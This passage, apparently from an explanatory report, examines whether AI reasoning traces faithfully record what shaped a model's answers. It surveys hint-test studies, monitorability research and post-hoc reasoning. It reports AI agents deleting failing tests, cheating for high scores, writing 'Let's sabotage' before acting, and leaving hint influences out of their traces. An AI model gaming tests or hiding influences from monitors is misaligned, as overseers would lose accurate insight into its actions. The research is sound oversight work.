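
None of these scores can be calculated from an action log alone. A log shows what the agent did in the situations it met, but the calculation also depends on what it would have done in others. The simulated car's policy was available in full, and Coscia's cancellation rules showed the jury part of his policy. Nobody has a human trader's policy in this form. An AI model may be easier to assess, because an investigator can rerun it under changed conditions and watch what it does.

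The method also needs a model of the situation, with a probability for every outcome. Someone can write one for a short stretch of road, but nobody could list all the states that an AI agent with a web browser and an email account might reach, let alone find the best and worst policies. An investigator would have to settle for a rough model of a small part of the task, and the scores would be only as accurate as that model.

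The choice of alternatives can matter even more. In the driving test, Cano Córdoba left out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that refuses to drive is not a fair comparison. That seems reasonable, but someone has to make this choice in every case. The trading figures from the Coscia case show how much can depend on it. If the goal is "the order trades", we can treat the observed fill rates as probabilities and assume that a trader could always bring the chance of a fill down to zero. We have to guess the highest chance available, which might be 60% for a trader willing to accept almost any price but only 3% for one who insists on a good price.

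| Orders | Share filled | Quotient if the best available is 60% | Quotient if the best available is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia's large orders in Chicago | 0.08% | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| High-frequency traders' orders, by the defence's figure | 2% | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Coscia and the ordinary high-frequency traders both look as if they were avoiding trades when measured against the 60% standard, but only Coscia does against the 3% standard. The 3% standard is fairer, because a trader who wants a good price will cancel many orders that could have traded at a bad one. However, it relies on an assumption about what honest traders want, which is close to what the calculation was meant to find out.

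Even when everyone agrees on the alternatives, the same actions can fit more than one goal. A delivery car whose only aim is to reach the end of the street quickly might drive in a way that makes hitting a pedestrian almost as likely as it could be. It would score highly for intending to hit the pedestrian, although any collision would be a side effect. Cano Córdoba writes of "evidence" of intentional behaviour, and acknowledges that an agent acting at random could produce such evidence by chance.

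Investigators can sometimes tell which of two goals was behind an action by finding a case where the goals would lead to different actions. For the agent that deleted a test, this would be a failing test for a feature still in use. If the agent has never encountered such a test, someone has to construct one.

A single event rarely offers such a contrast. Coscia's prosecutors had hundreds of thousands of orders to compare, but if he had placed and cancelled just one large order, they would have had almost nothing to compare it with. Repetition can rule out luck, but it does not raise agency, because agency is an average. A thousand collisions on the same icy road would give the same low agency as one. By the 3% standard in the table, a trader's agency is 0.03, far below the threshold in the driving test, however many orders the trader places. Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds arbitrary and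 expects users to set them for each application, with a stricter standard for a criminal charge than for a civil claim.

An incident with an AI agent may well be a single event, such as one deleted test or one message sent to the wrong person. The log then fits several intentions about equally well. Unless someone can run the agent again, the best remaining evidence of its intention may be what it wrote before it acted.

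## How does a reasoning trace differ from recorded speech?

A pilot can think without speaking, but a language model uses what it has already written in its reasoning trace to produce the rest. The model could not reach its answer to some questions without that text, though on others the text makes almost no difference.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, it turns the text so far into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one below. The top layer gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning trace of 2,000 tokens takes 2,000 runs, and the model then writes its answer or tool call in the same way.

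A large model performs billions of calculations for each token it adds to the trace. If the model gave "delete" a probability of 55% and "keep" 40%, the reader sees only the word that the software picked. The trace also omits the activations, the numbers that the model's layers pass to one another, and an ordinary action log does not store them either.

Some information passes from one token to the next without appearing in the text. While the model works on a later token, each layer can draw on what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. But this information can only move upward through the layers. If a result first appears at layer 70 of an 80-layer model, later passes have only ten layers in which to build on it. To use that result in the lower layers, the model has to write it down. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*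 that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point.

The model also has the same number of layers however hard the question is. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a search has no fixed length, since each step depends on what the last one found and the search ends only when it succeeds. A single pass through the layers ends after a fixed number of steps, but by writing down its progress, a model can continue for as many steps as the problem takes.

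### What training rewards

Models learn to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make it more likely to write what it wrote in the successful ones. In the simplest version, the score depends only on the final answer. For example, an attempt at a sum that reaches the right total earns the same reward whether the steps it sets out produced that total or had nothing to do with it.

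Training of this kind puts some pressure on reasoning steps to be relevant and accurate, because a wrong figure halfway through a calculation tends to spoil the answer. There is no similar pressure to mention every influence on the answer, or to announce the answer as soon as the model has settled on it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners rely on speakers to be relevant, truthful, clear and no more long-winded than necessary. They argue that reasoning models are not cooperative speakers in this sense, because the reward usually covers relevance and truthfulness but not clarity or brevity.

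Leaving the trace out of the reward also helps investigators. Developers usually train a model's final answers to look helpful and harmless, so a model may learn to keep an admission out of its answer. Training puts less pressure on it to keep the same admission out of a trace that isn't scored. Korbak and colleagues cite traces in which models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" and then did roughly what they had written.

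Training a model's answers to please people may also change its traces, because the same network writes both. Heavy reinforcement learning could also make the traces drift away from readable English. The effect seems to have been small so far. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading models examined did not materially reduce monitorability. This does not establish that the traces were faithful, because a reader can often detect misbehaviour even from a trace that poorly describes how the model reached its answer.

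### Working memory and after-the-fact accounts

Suppose someone asks a model to multiply 4,738 by 629, which it cannot do in a single pass. It writes that 4,738 × 600 is 2,842,800, that 4,738 × 29 is 137,402, and that the total is 2,980,202. The trace is working memory here, because the last step needs the two products and the model gets them by reading what it wrote. If someone changed the second product to 137,502 and let the model continue, the total should come out 100 too high, unless the model noticed the error.

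Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It writes that Sydney is the largest city, that people often mistake Sydney for the capital, and that the government sits in Canberra, then answers "Canberra". Most models would give this answer with no trace at all, and many would probably still give it if someone replaced the trace with a muddled argument for Sydney. The original trace is true and reasonably justifies the answer, but the model did not need it to find the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning and describes the answer as "pre-committed". *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between a trace that serves as computation and one that serves as rationalisation.

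Boppana and colleagues looked for both in two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, using multiple-choice questions. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final choice from its activations. They also used a separate model to check whether the text of the unfinished trace had indicated an answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader of the text can, the trace lags behind what is happening inside the model.

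One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction did not change. Another question was about the output of a line of Python code. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, an older version of the language. At step 38 the model wrote about how Python 3 differs, and its written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

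Over whole sets of questions, the lag depended heavily on difficulty. The team compared how fast the probe and the reader of the text improved as the trace grew, using a score on which zero means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the score was 0.417 on a general-knowledge test that relies mostly on recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its traces lagged noticeably even on the harder test. On the same questions, the answers of larger models in the DeepSeek family also tended to become predictable earlier. A task that needs working memory today may therefore not need it in a more capable model.

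These results are good evidence that much of the text on easy questions is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that the model has "decided", since a probe can detect a strong leaning that a later step might still have overturned. The tests also had four fixed options, and few of an AI agent's choices are so clearly defined. An agent that deletes a failing test may need a long trace to find the right file but hardly any to decide to delete it. Its trace would then be working memory for the search but an after-the-fact account of the choice an investigator most wants to understand.

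The wording of a reasoning trace is a poor guide to whether the reasoning produced the answer or was written afterward to justify it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to reason after the fact. They put the correct answer in the prompt, asked for plausible reasoning, and trained the model to respond with the same reasoning text used in ordinary training. In one problem, the task was to find the fewest swaps that would make the digits of 10001111001110 alternate. The string has eight ones and six zeros, so no number of swaps will work. This argument is equally sound whether the writer started from the count or from the answer.

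Expressions of doubt are a little more informative. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to the recall questions, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step when the probe was not highly confident throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found that the change inside the model tended to come before the written change of mind in some tests and after it in others. An investigator can therefore be sure that a sentence in the trace came before a tool call, but not that it came before the decision.

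### People thinking aloud

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people who think aloud can report what they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might report the 7, the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765. Someone adding 3 and 4 can report only the numbers and the answer, because the sum comes straight from long-term memory. The model's long multiplication and its answer about Canberra differ in much the same way, except that the model can write a paragraph of reasoning for either.

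In the experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, what people said they were about to do closely matched what they did. In one card-sorting study, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Omissions were much more common. People tended to leave out practised routines, and they spoke less when a task became demanding. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". These omissions seriously limit cockpit recordings, because an emergency is demanding and full of practised routines.

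They also held that thinking aloud doesn't change the sequence of people's thoughts, though it may slow them down. In one study, people who thought aloud solved as many problems as people who worked in silence but took about 50% longer. By contrast, people who had to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, found more efficient solutions. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, later drew a sharper contrast between thinking aloud and explaining one's thoughts to somebody else.

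Later work suggests that even plain thinking aloud can affect performance. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that it improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. Talking can make people do worse on other tasks, such as recognising faces. So speech can sometimes help a person think, much as a trace helps a model, but a person can usually think without it.

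### People explaining their choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reached a much more pessimistic view by asking people why they had done things. In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

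In an older experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. Many were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging, and then thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a different hint, which Maier had shown to be useless, and all of them credited that one instead.

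Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behavior infer what plausibly influenced them instead of remembering what did, and that they are right when the real cause is a plausible one. A language model could produce a convincing reason in a similar way, since it has learned from human writing what reasons people usually give. Researchers have found that models' traces often omit an influence that changed the answer.

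Ericsson and Simon replied that in most of these studies, researchers asked people for information they had never attended to, and often asked too late. They also noted that Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know their current focus of attention and their plans. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that in the stocking study, a pair's position might have made it look brighter. A shopper who cited its brightness would then have given the real reason for the choice, even though the pair was no brighter than the others. Another shopper might have taken "why?" as a request to defend the choice rather than explain its cause.

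In a recent set of experiments, people were much better informed about their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The team estimated the actual weights from the choices and calculated, for each person, the correlation between reported and estimated weights. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. The people choosing were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were probably not just inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

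The two sets of results are compatible because a renter who compares kitchens and traffic noise is attending to them, while a shopper has no reason to attend to where a pair of stockings lies on a table. For an investigator, a pilot's remark about what they are about to do is therefore better evidence than the same pilot's later explanation of why. A trace mixes plans and explanations, so giving them equal weight would be unwise. This advice rests on research about people, though, and a model may reach the plan it writes in a very different way.

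### Cockpit speech and traces compared

| | Cockpit speech | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Who the words are for | Usually the other pilot, the cabin crew or a controller | Usually nobody, though later steps of the same model use them |
| Effect on the action | Another person may act on them, and speaking may help the speaker think | Large if the model needs the written steps, slight if it had already settled on an answer |
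| What goes unsaid | Private thoughts, practised routines and much of what happens under pressure | The computation behind each token, and any influence the model does not write about |
| Questions afterwards | Possible if the pilot survives, but memory is unreliable | Possible while the model remains available, but the reply is newly written text |
| Original or summary | Original sound, though the public may get only a transcript or paraphrase | Raw trace, though many providers show outsiders only a summary |

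A reasoning trace is a stronger record than speech when the model needs the trace to compute its answer. The captain who smelled burning could have pulled the thrust lever back just as well without speaking, but a model that skips the intermediate products in a long multiplication will probably get the answer wrong. This dependence comes from the design of current models. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a statement from an industry body of leading AI developers, says that standard designs cannot reason at length without a trace, and advises developers to prefer designs that keep this property. The advice seems sound, but a model's need for a trace ensures only that some of the information it uses is in the text. Other information that matters may still be missing, and a reader may not understand what is there.

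A reasoning trace is weaker than recorded speech because no second crew member hears it and answers. If the captain says the smell is from the left engine, the first officer can reply that it seems stronger on the right. Investigators learn something whether the captain then reconsiders or the two disagree. On EgyptAir 990, the captain asked what was happening and the relief first officer only repeated his earlier phrase, which reveals more than the phrase alone. A model can write "wait" and correct itself, but the correction comes from the same model that made the mistake. A false assumption early in a trace can go unchallenged for thousands of words.

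A listener can also give a speaker a reason to lie. On Air India 171, for example, a pilot who had deliberately cut off the fuel would have had reason to deny it when a colleague asked. A model has less incentive to mislead in a reasoning trace that nobody rewards or punishes.

When several AI agents work together, the messages they send one another are the closest thing to crew conversation. An agent that receives an instruction can query or refuse it, and the action log keeps the exchange. For a single agent, Korbak and colleagues suggest that the automated system reading its trace could also question the agent. Guan and colleagues tried follow-up questions and found, in preliminary results, that the reasoning that models wrote in response made their behaviour substantially easier to detect in many tests. However, the questions came after the model had acted, so its replies could also be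 after-the-fact accounts, like those Maier's subjects readily gave when he asked how they had thought of the pendulum.

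## How often do reasoning traces leave out what shaped the answer?

Norman Maier knew what had given his subjects the idea of a pendulum because he had set the cord swinging himself. Researchers test reasoning traces on the same principle, by planting something likely to sway a model's answer and then looking for it in the trace.

### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again in a separate run with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model chose C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably changed the answer. The researcher counts only these cases, because a hint that changed nothing doesn't need to appear in the trace. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the trace mentions the hint.

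Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a hint, and switches to the hinted answer on 200 of them. If it mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 traces, the disclosure rate is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. The other 800 questions do not count, even if the model discusses the hint in some of their traces.

The hint may not have caused all 200 switches. A model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and some of these changes will land on the hinted option by luck. One way to estimate how many is to count the changes to options that nobody hinted at. With four options, a model that abandons its first answer can move to the hinted option or to either of two others. If it moved to those two on 80 questions, or 40 each, then about 40 of the 200 switches would probably have happened anyway. The hint caused the other 160, a fraction of 0.8. Luo, Nahian and colleagues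 (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use a factor α to allow for chance switches:

corrected disclosure rate = min(uncorrected rate ÷ α, 1)

With α at 0.8, the 25% in the example becomes about 31%. This assumes that all 50 mentions come from the 160 real cases. If some come from switches that happened by chance, the corrected rate is too high, and without the cap it could exceed 100%.

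*CRoS* (2026) describes a test that avoids most of this problem. It takes open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly and adds hints that suggest a particular wrong answer. The model is unlikely to give that answer by chance.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that features such as a suggested answer swayed models whose traces never mentioned them. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, then tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

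### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters are public, from nine developers. Each model answered 498 questions on general academic subjects and graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options, which left nothing in the text for a trace to mention, so the main results cover the other five. Those five changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the overall disclosure rate was 69.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, 89.9%, and Seed-1.6-Flash the lowest, 39.7%.

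Young had two automated systems judge the traces. One was Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other began with a keyword search that accepted any trace containing a telling phrase, such as "professor believes", and passed the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, keywords and panel |
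|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden formatting tags contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two systems differ most on the professor's opinion, probably because a trace can mention the professor and then argue for the professor's answer as if on its merits. The keyword search counts this as disclosure, but a stricter judge may not. The models' relative rankings are only roughly the same under both systems, although Young says they hold. Qwen3.5-27B falls from first with the keyword system to seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think rises from ninth to third.

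DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, almost double what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a more generous judge could all have contributed. Young's figures may also be somewhat too low, because Young counts every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint, without correcting for chance. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the particular hints and judge as well as the model, so it is misleading to quote it as a fixed property of the model.

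The differences between hints are more useful to an investigator. Models disclosed using stolen answers and grading tricks in their traces far more often than they disclosed deferring to an expert or to an earlier answer. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations. The hint about unauthorised access also told the model to use the information, which may have made it harder to leave out. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers (2025) found an even larger contrast when they gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the pattern holds more widely, traces are most likely to leave out ordinary influences that nobody would think to hide, such as a wish to agree with the user.

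Model size told Young very little about disclosure. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Young also compared the traces with the answers users see, this time using only keywords. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a final answer usually states the result briefly and omits most of the trace. Either way, a log that keeps only final answers would lose most of the disclosures.

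### Cues that arrive through tools

An AI agent gets much of its information from tools, for example when it searches a mailbox or opens a file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether faithfulness depends on whether information comes from a tool or from the user. Their evaluation, FACE-Eval, contains 5,000 prompts with a cue about the user's preferences and 100 without. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. Cues appear either in the user's message or in a tool result, with the same wording in both places. They are either plain summaries of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer those views.

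They also set a stricter standard than the usual hint test. A trace could note that the user is liberal and then argue for resettlement without ever connecting the two. Gema and colleagues count a trace only if it records a decision to tailor the answer to the user. They calculate three rates:

cue-following rate = answers that match the cue ÷ all answers given with a cue

commitment rate = matching answers whose trace records the decision ÷ all matching answers

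unrecorded adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − commitment rate)

If half of a model's answers match the cue and 40% of those have a trace that records the decision, the rate of unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers. This rate is useful because a low commitment rate matters little in a model that rarely follows cues.

All 15 open-weight models in the study, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, had lower commitment rates when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 points higher on every model when the cue came from a tool.

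Part of this gap may be due to chance. Each preference has two sides, so an answer can match the cue even if the model ignored it, leaving no decision for the trace to record. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, which helps but does not show that the cue produced the answer. Across the models, between 43% and 58% of answers matched the cue, with the lowest figure for raw material from tools. If models attend less to what tools return, a larger share of the matches there will be accidental, and the commitment rate will fall for that reason alone. OLMo 3.1-32B, which had the widest gap, also seldom followed cues from tools.

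Difficulty reading the cues is a less likely explanation. Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models to identify the preference from the cue alone, and each got more than 80% right. When they compared summaries and raw material that the models rated about equally clear, the summaries still had higher commitment rates. They could not establish why the route matters. Models may have learned to treat tool results as background, or to credit users and tools differently.

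Telling the models to attribute each piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer did not reliably help. The gap in unrecorded adoption between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the traces mentioned cues in the user's message less often. Longer reasoning reduced unrecorded adoption in the two GPT-OSS models but made no clear difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

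FACE-Eval resembles an agent's work more than a multiple-choice exam does, but it covers only one response after one tool call, which the researchers wrote into the transcript. An agent working for hours decides what to look up and may combine hundreds of results. Disclosure could be worse in such work because there is more to leave out, or better because a model has to write down intermediate results when a task takes many dependent steps. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring an answer may need little step-by-step reasoning, so a model may be able to do it without writing about it in the trace. They cite a longer test by Thaman (2026), in which agents used tools over many steps and could cheat to get a high score. The trace contained an explicit rationale for cheating in 72% of the episodes where agents cheated.

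### Tests without a planted cue

A hint test can find only the influences that researchers thought to plant, but they can also change a detail already in the question. In an experiment by Matton and colleagues (2025), described by Luo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B was a 26-year-old woman, and the model preferred B in 74% of trials. When the experimenters swapped only the genders, it preferred A in 70%. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits or skills in more than 80% of trials and their ages in more than 60%, but never their gender.

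To score many factors at once, a researcher changes each detail in turn, measures how far the model's answers shift, and compares this with how often its explanations cite that detail as an influence. The correlation between the two would be 1 if the explanations cited details in proportion to their influence. Luo and colleagues found correlations of 0.27 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.34 for Gemma-4-12B on questions with a planted hint. They had selected questions where the hint changed the answer, so the correlations are probably higher on ordinary questions.

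Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a more general test that does not depend on a list of details. They call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt matters to the answer should reach it through the trace instead of taking a shortcut. They ask three things of a trace:

sufficiency: H(A | C) is low

completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

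necessity: A depends causally on C

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the trace. I(P; A | C) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt would then remove. Suppose a trace compares options B and D without choosing between them. A reader can only give each a 50% chance, which is one bit of uncertainty, so the trace is not sufficient. If the prompt contains a hint for B that makes the reader certain of the answer, the prompt removes that bit, so the trace is also incomplete. If the model would still answer B after someone deleted or rewrote the trace, the trace is not necessary.

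The first two properties are not entirely independent, although Jia and colleagues describe all three as logically independent. The prompt cannot remove more uncertainty about the answer than the trace leaves, so a trace that fully determines the answer is automatically complete. Suppose a model follows the professor's hint, invents a chemical argument for B and ends with "so the answer is B". The trace is sufficient and complete by these definitions, although it never mentions the professor. Checking for completeness in this sense reveals an answer that does not follow from the trace, but not a missing reason if the trace gives a false one that leads to the same answer.

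The team measured these properties by using a separate model to estimate how well a trace predicts the answer, blocking the part of the model that writes the answer from reading either the prompt or the trace, and calculating how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each. They checked the results against a hint test, where the disclosure rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The prediction and sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order as the hint test, but the necessity measure that blocked access to the trace reversed the order. Comparing only two models provides weak evidence, because a measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

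Necessity is the easiest of the three to test directly. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting traces short or inserting mistakes. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% partway through the trace. The model continued from the false figure and got 6%, so it was clearly using the written trace. Because 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

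On other tasks, the same model's answers mostly did not depend on its trace. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports similar variation between newer models. MiniMax-M2.5 depended on its written steps in at least 66% of cases on every task, including one-word film reviews. Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B depended on theirs in only 28% to 35% of cases, even when a review contained conflicting opinions, such as bad acting but a beautiful story.

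### Text written after the answer is settled

A trace can be unnecessary because the model settled on its answer early and went on writing. Boppana and colleagues found this on questions that rely on recall. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each reasoning step, they decoded the model's activations into a probability for the correct answer. They treated the model as committed once that probability passed 30%, and separately checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

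Their main score is the share of steps at which the two agree. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model commits to an answer at step 4, and the answer first appears in the text at step 10. The two agree at steps 1 to 3, before the model has committed or the text has given an answer, and at step 10, when both have happened. That is four steps out of ten, so the score is 40%.

The average across all models and tasks was 61.9%. Scores varied far more between tasks than between models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.4% on explicit logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.4% on planning problems. In one of those planning problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had committed to its answer by the first step but continued writing.

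Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into overlapping types. In 58.0% of them, the model's internal prediction had already stabilised while it was still producing text that looked like deliberation. They tested whether this text affected the answer by replacing it with text from elsewhere. Accuracy hardly changed, but it fell more when they replaced nearby or random steps. Accuracy was also about 8 percentage points higher when they cut the trace off at one of these steps than at a random step. This is good evidence that much of the later text was not needed for the answer.

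It is weaker evidence about the rest of the mismatches. A low score partly reflects the normal practice of putting the answer at the end of written reasoning. The text check also looks only for the correct answer's wording, so a trace that mentions the right option while still considering it may count as having reached it. The internal measure follows only the correct answer, so it cannot show when a model settled on a wrong one, and investigators will often be dealing with wrong answers.

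Text that comes after the decision can still be accurate, as the trace about Canberra was, but it is hard to identify by reading. Li and colleagues gave three language models only the text. The models labelled 82% of the inspected cases as early commitment and seldom recognised that the later steps no longer affected the answer.

### Correct answers with invalid steps

A trace can lead to the right answer without containing a valid argument for it. Validity is hard to measure in ordinary prose, so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models of 124 million parameters each on problems that took up to 15 operations to solve. All the training traces were valid and had no unnecessary steps.

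On problems like those in training, the models' answers and traces were nearly always both right. On longer problems with 23 operations, the model answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces passed every grammar and arithmetic check and failed only because a step used a quantity that the problem did not call for.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. A salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (a part of the intestine). To find the number of organs per manatee, a solver should add the glands to the ilea. A trace that adds the number of manatees to the ilea reasons wrongly, but its arithmetic and answer are still correct because both numbers happen to be 21.

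The team also trained models on deliberately bad traces. One model, trained on problems paired with traces from unrelated problems, never produced a valid trace but still answered 82% of problems of the familiar length correctly. Most of its correct answers were on short problems. At 15 operations its accuracy was 20%, not far above the 15% it would have got by always answering zero. Another model was trained on traces in which the researchers had shuffled 10% of the words and symbols. It also never produced a valid trace, but it did about as well as the model trained on clean traces, even on the longest problems.

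Puduppully and colleagues do not conclude that traces are useless or that the models did not reason. Their checker tests whether a trace is a valid solution, not whether it reflects what happened inside the model. If the model did confuse the manatees with the glands, the trace is a faithful record of a mistake. The models were also tiny and trained on a single kind of problem, so the 31.6% figure should not be applied to commercial systems. The growth in errors is more worrying, because it occurred when problems were merely longer than those in training, with no reward for hiding anything. An investigator who accepts a trace because the arithmetic works and the outcome was right could easily miss such an error, particularly on an unfamiliar task.

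### Omission and deceit

Different tests often give conflicting results for the same trace. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave hints to three small models and found that in every setting, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. Replacing the failed traces with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. In those cases, the model was using the trace even though it left out the hint.

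A hint can also influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it. If a professor recommends B, the model may write an argument for B that it would not otherwise have written, and that argument may then lead it to answer B. Zaman and Srivastava separated the part of a hint's effect that passed through the trace from the part that bypassed it, and found that unmentioned hints acted partly through the trace. They conclude that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful, since any readable account of billions of calculations must leave things out. Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not.

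The distinction is right, but it doesn't help an investigator much. If the model came up with an argument for B only because of the professor's remark, the argument is a real part of how it reached its answer, but it doesn't show a reader that the remark mattered. If the remark came from someone trying to manipulate the model, its influence is the most important thing the trace could have recorded.

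Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions are a matter of chance. They had each model answer the same question many times and measured how often a batch of traces included at least one that mentioned the hint. For one model given the professor's hint, nearly 90% of batches of 16 did. However, if each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, about 89% of such batches would include a mention. After an incident there is only one original trace, which would have just that 13% chance. More samples also made little difference when the hint was in formatting tags or a visual pattern.

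None of these tests shows that a model intended to deceive. The shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had swayed them were not lying, because they did not know it had. A model might likewise omit a hint because the hint's effect never became part of the text, or because training taught it to write tidy arguments. Gema and colleagues state that their results do not show deliberate concealment.

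One of Luo and colleagues' results looks more suspicious. Without special instructions, the disclosure rate was 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma-4-12B. When the researchers told the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed, the rates fell to 1.9% and zero. These lower rates cover only cases in which the models still followed the opinion. Models that were concealing the influence would produce this result, but models that had tried to obey the instruction and were swayed anyway would have written much the same explanations.

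## What can an investigator conclude from an incomplete trace?

The Germanwings co-pilot said nothing during the fatal descent, but the cockpit microphones picked up his breathing, which showed that he was alive. A reasoning trace can be useful in the same limited way, since it may omit a professor's hint or most of the calculation behind an answer and still contain the sentence an investigator needs.

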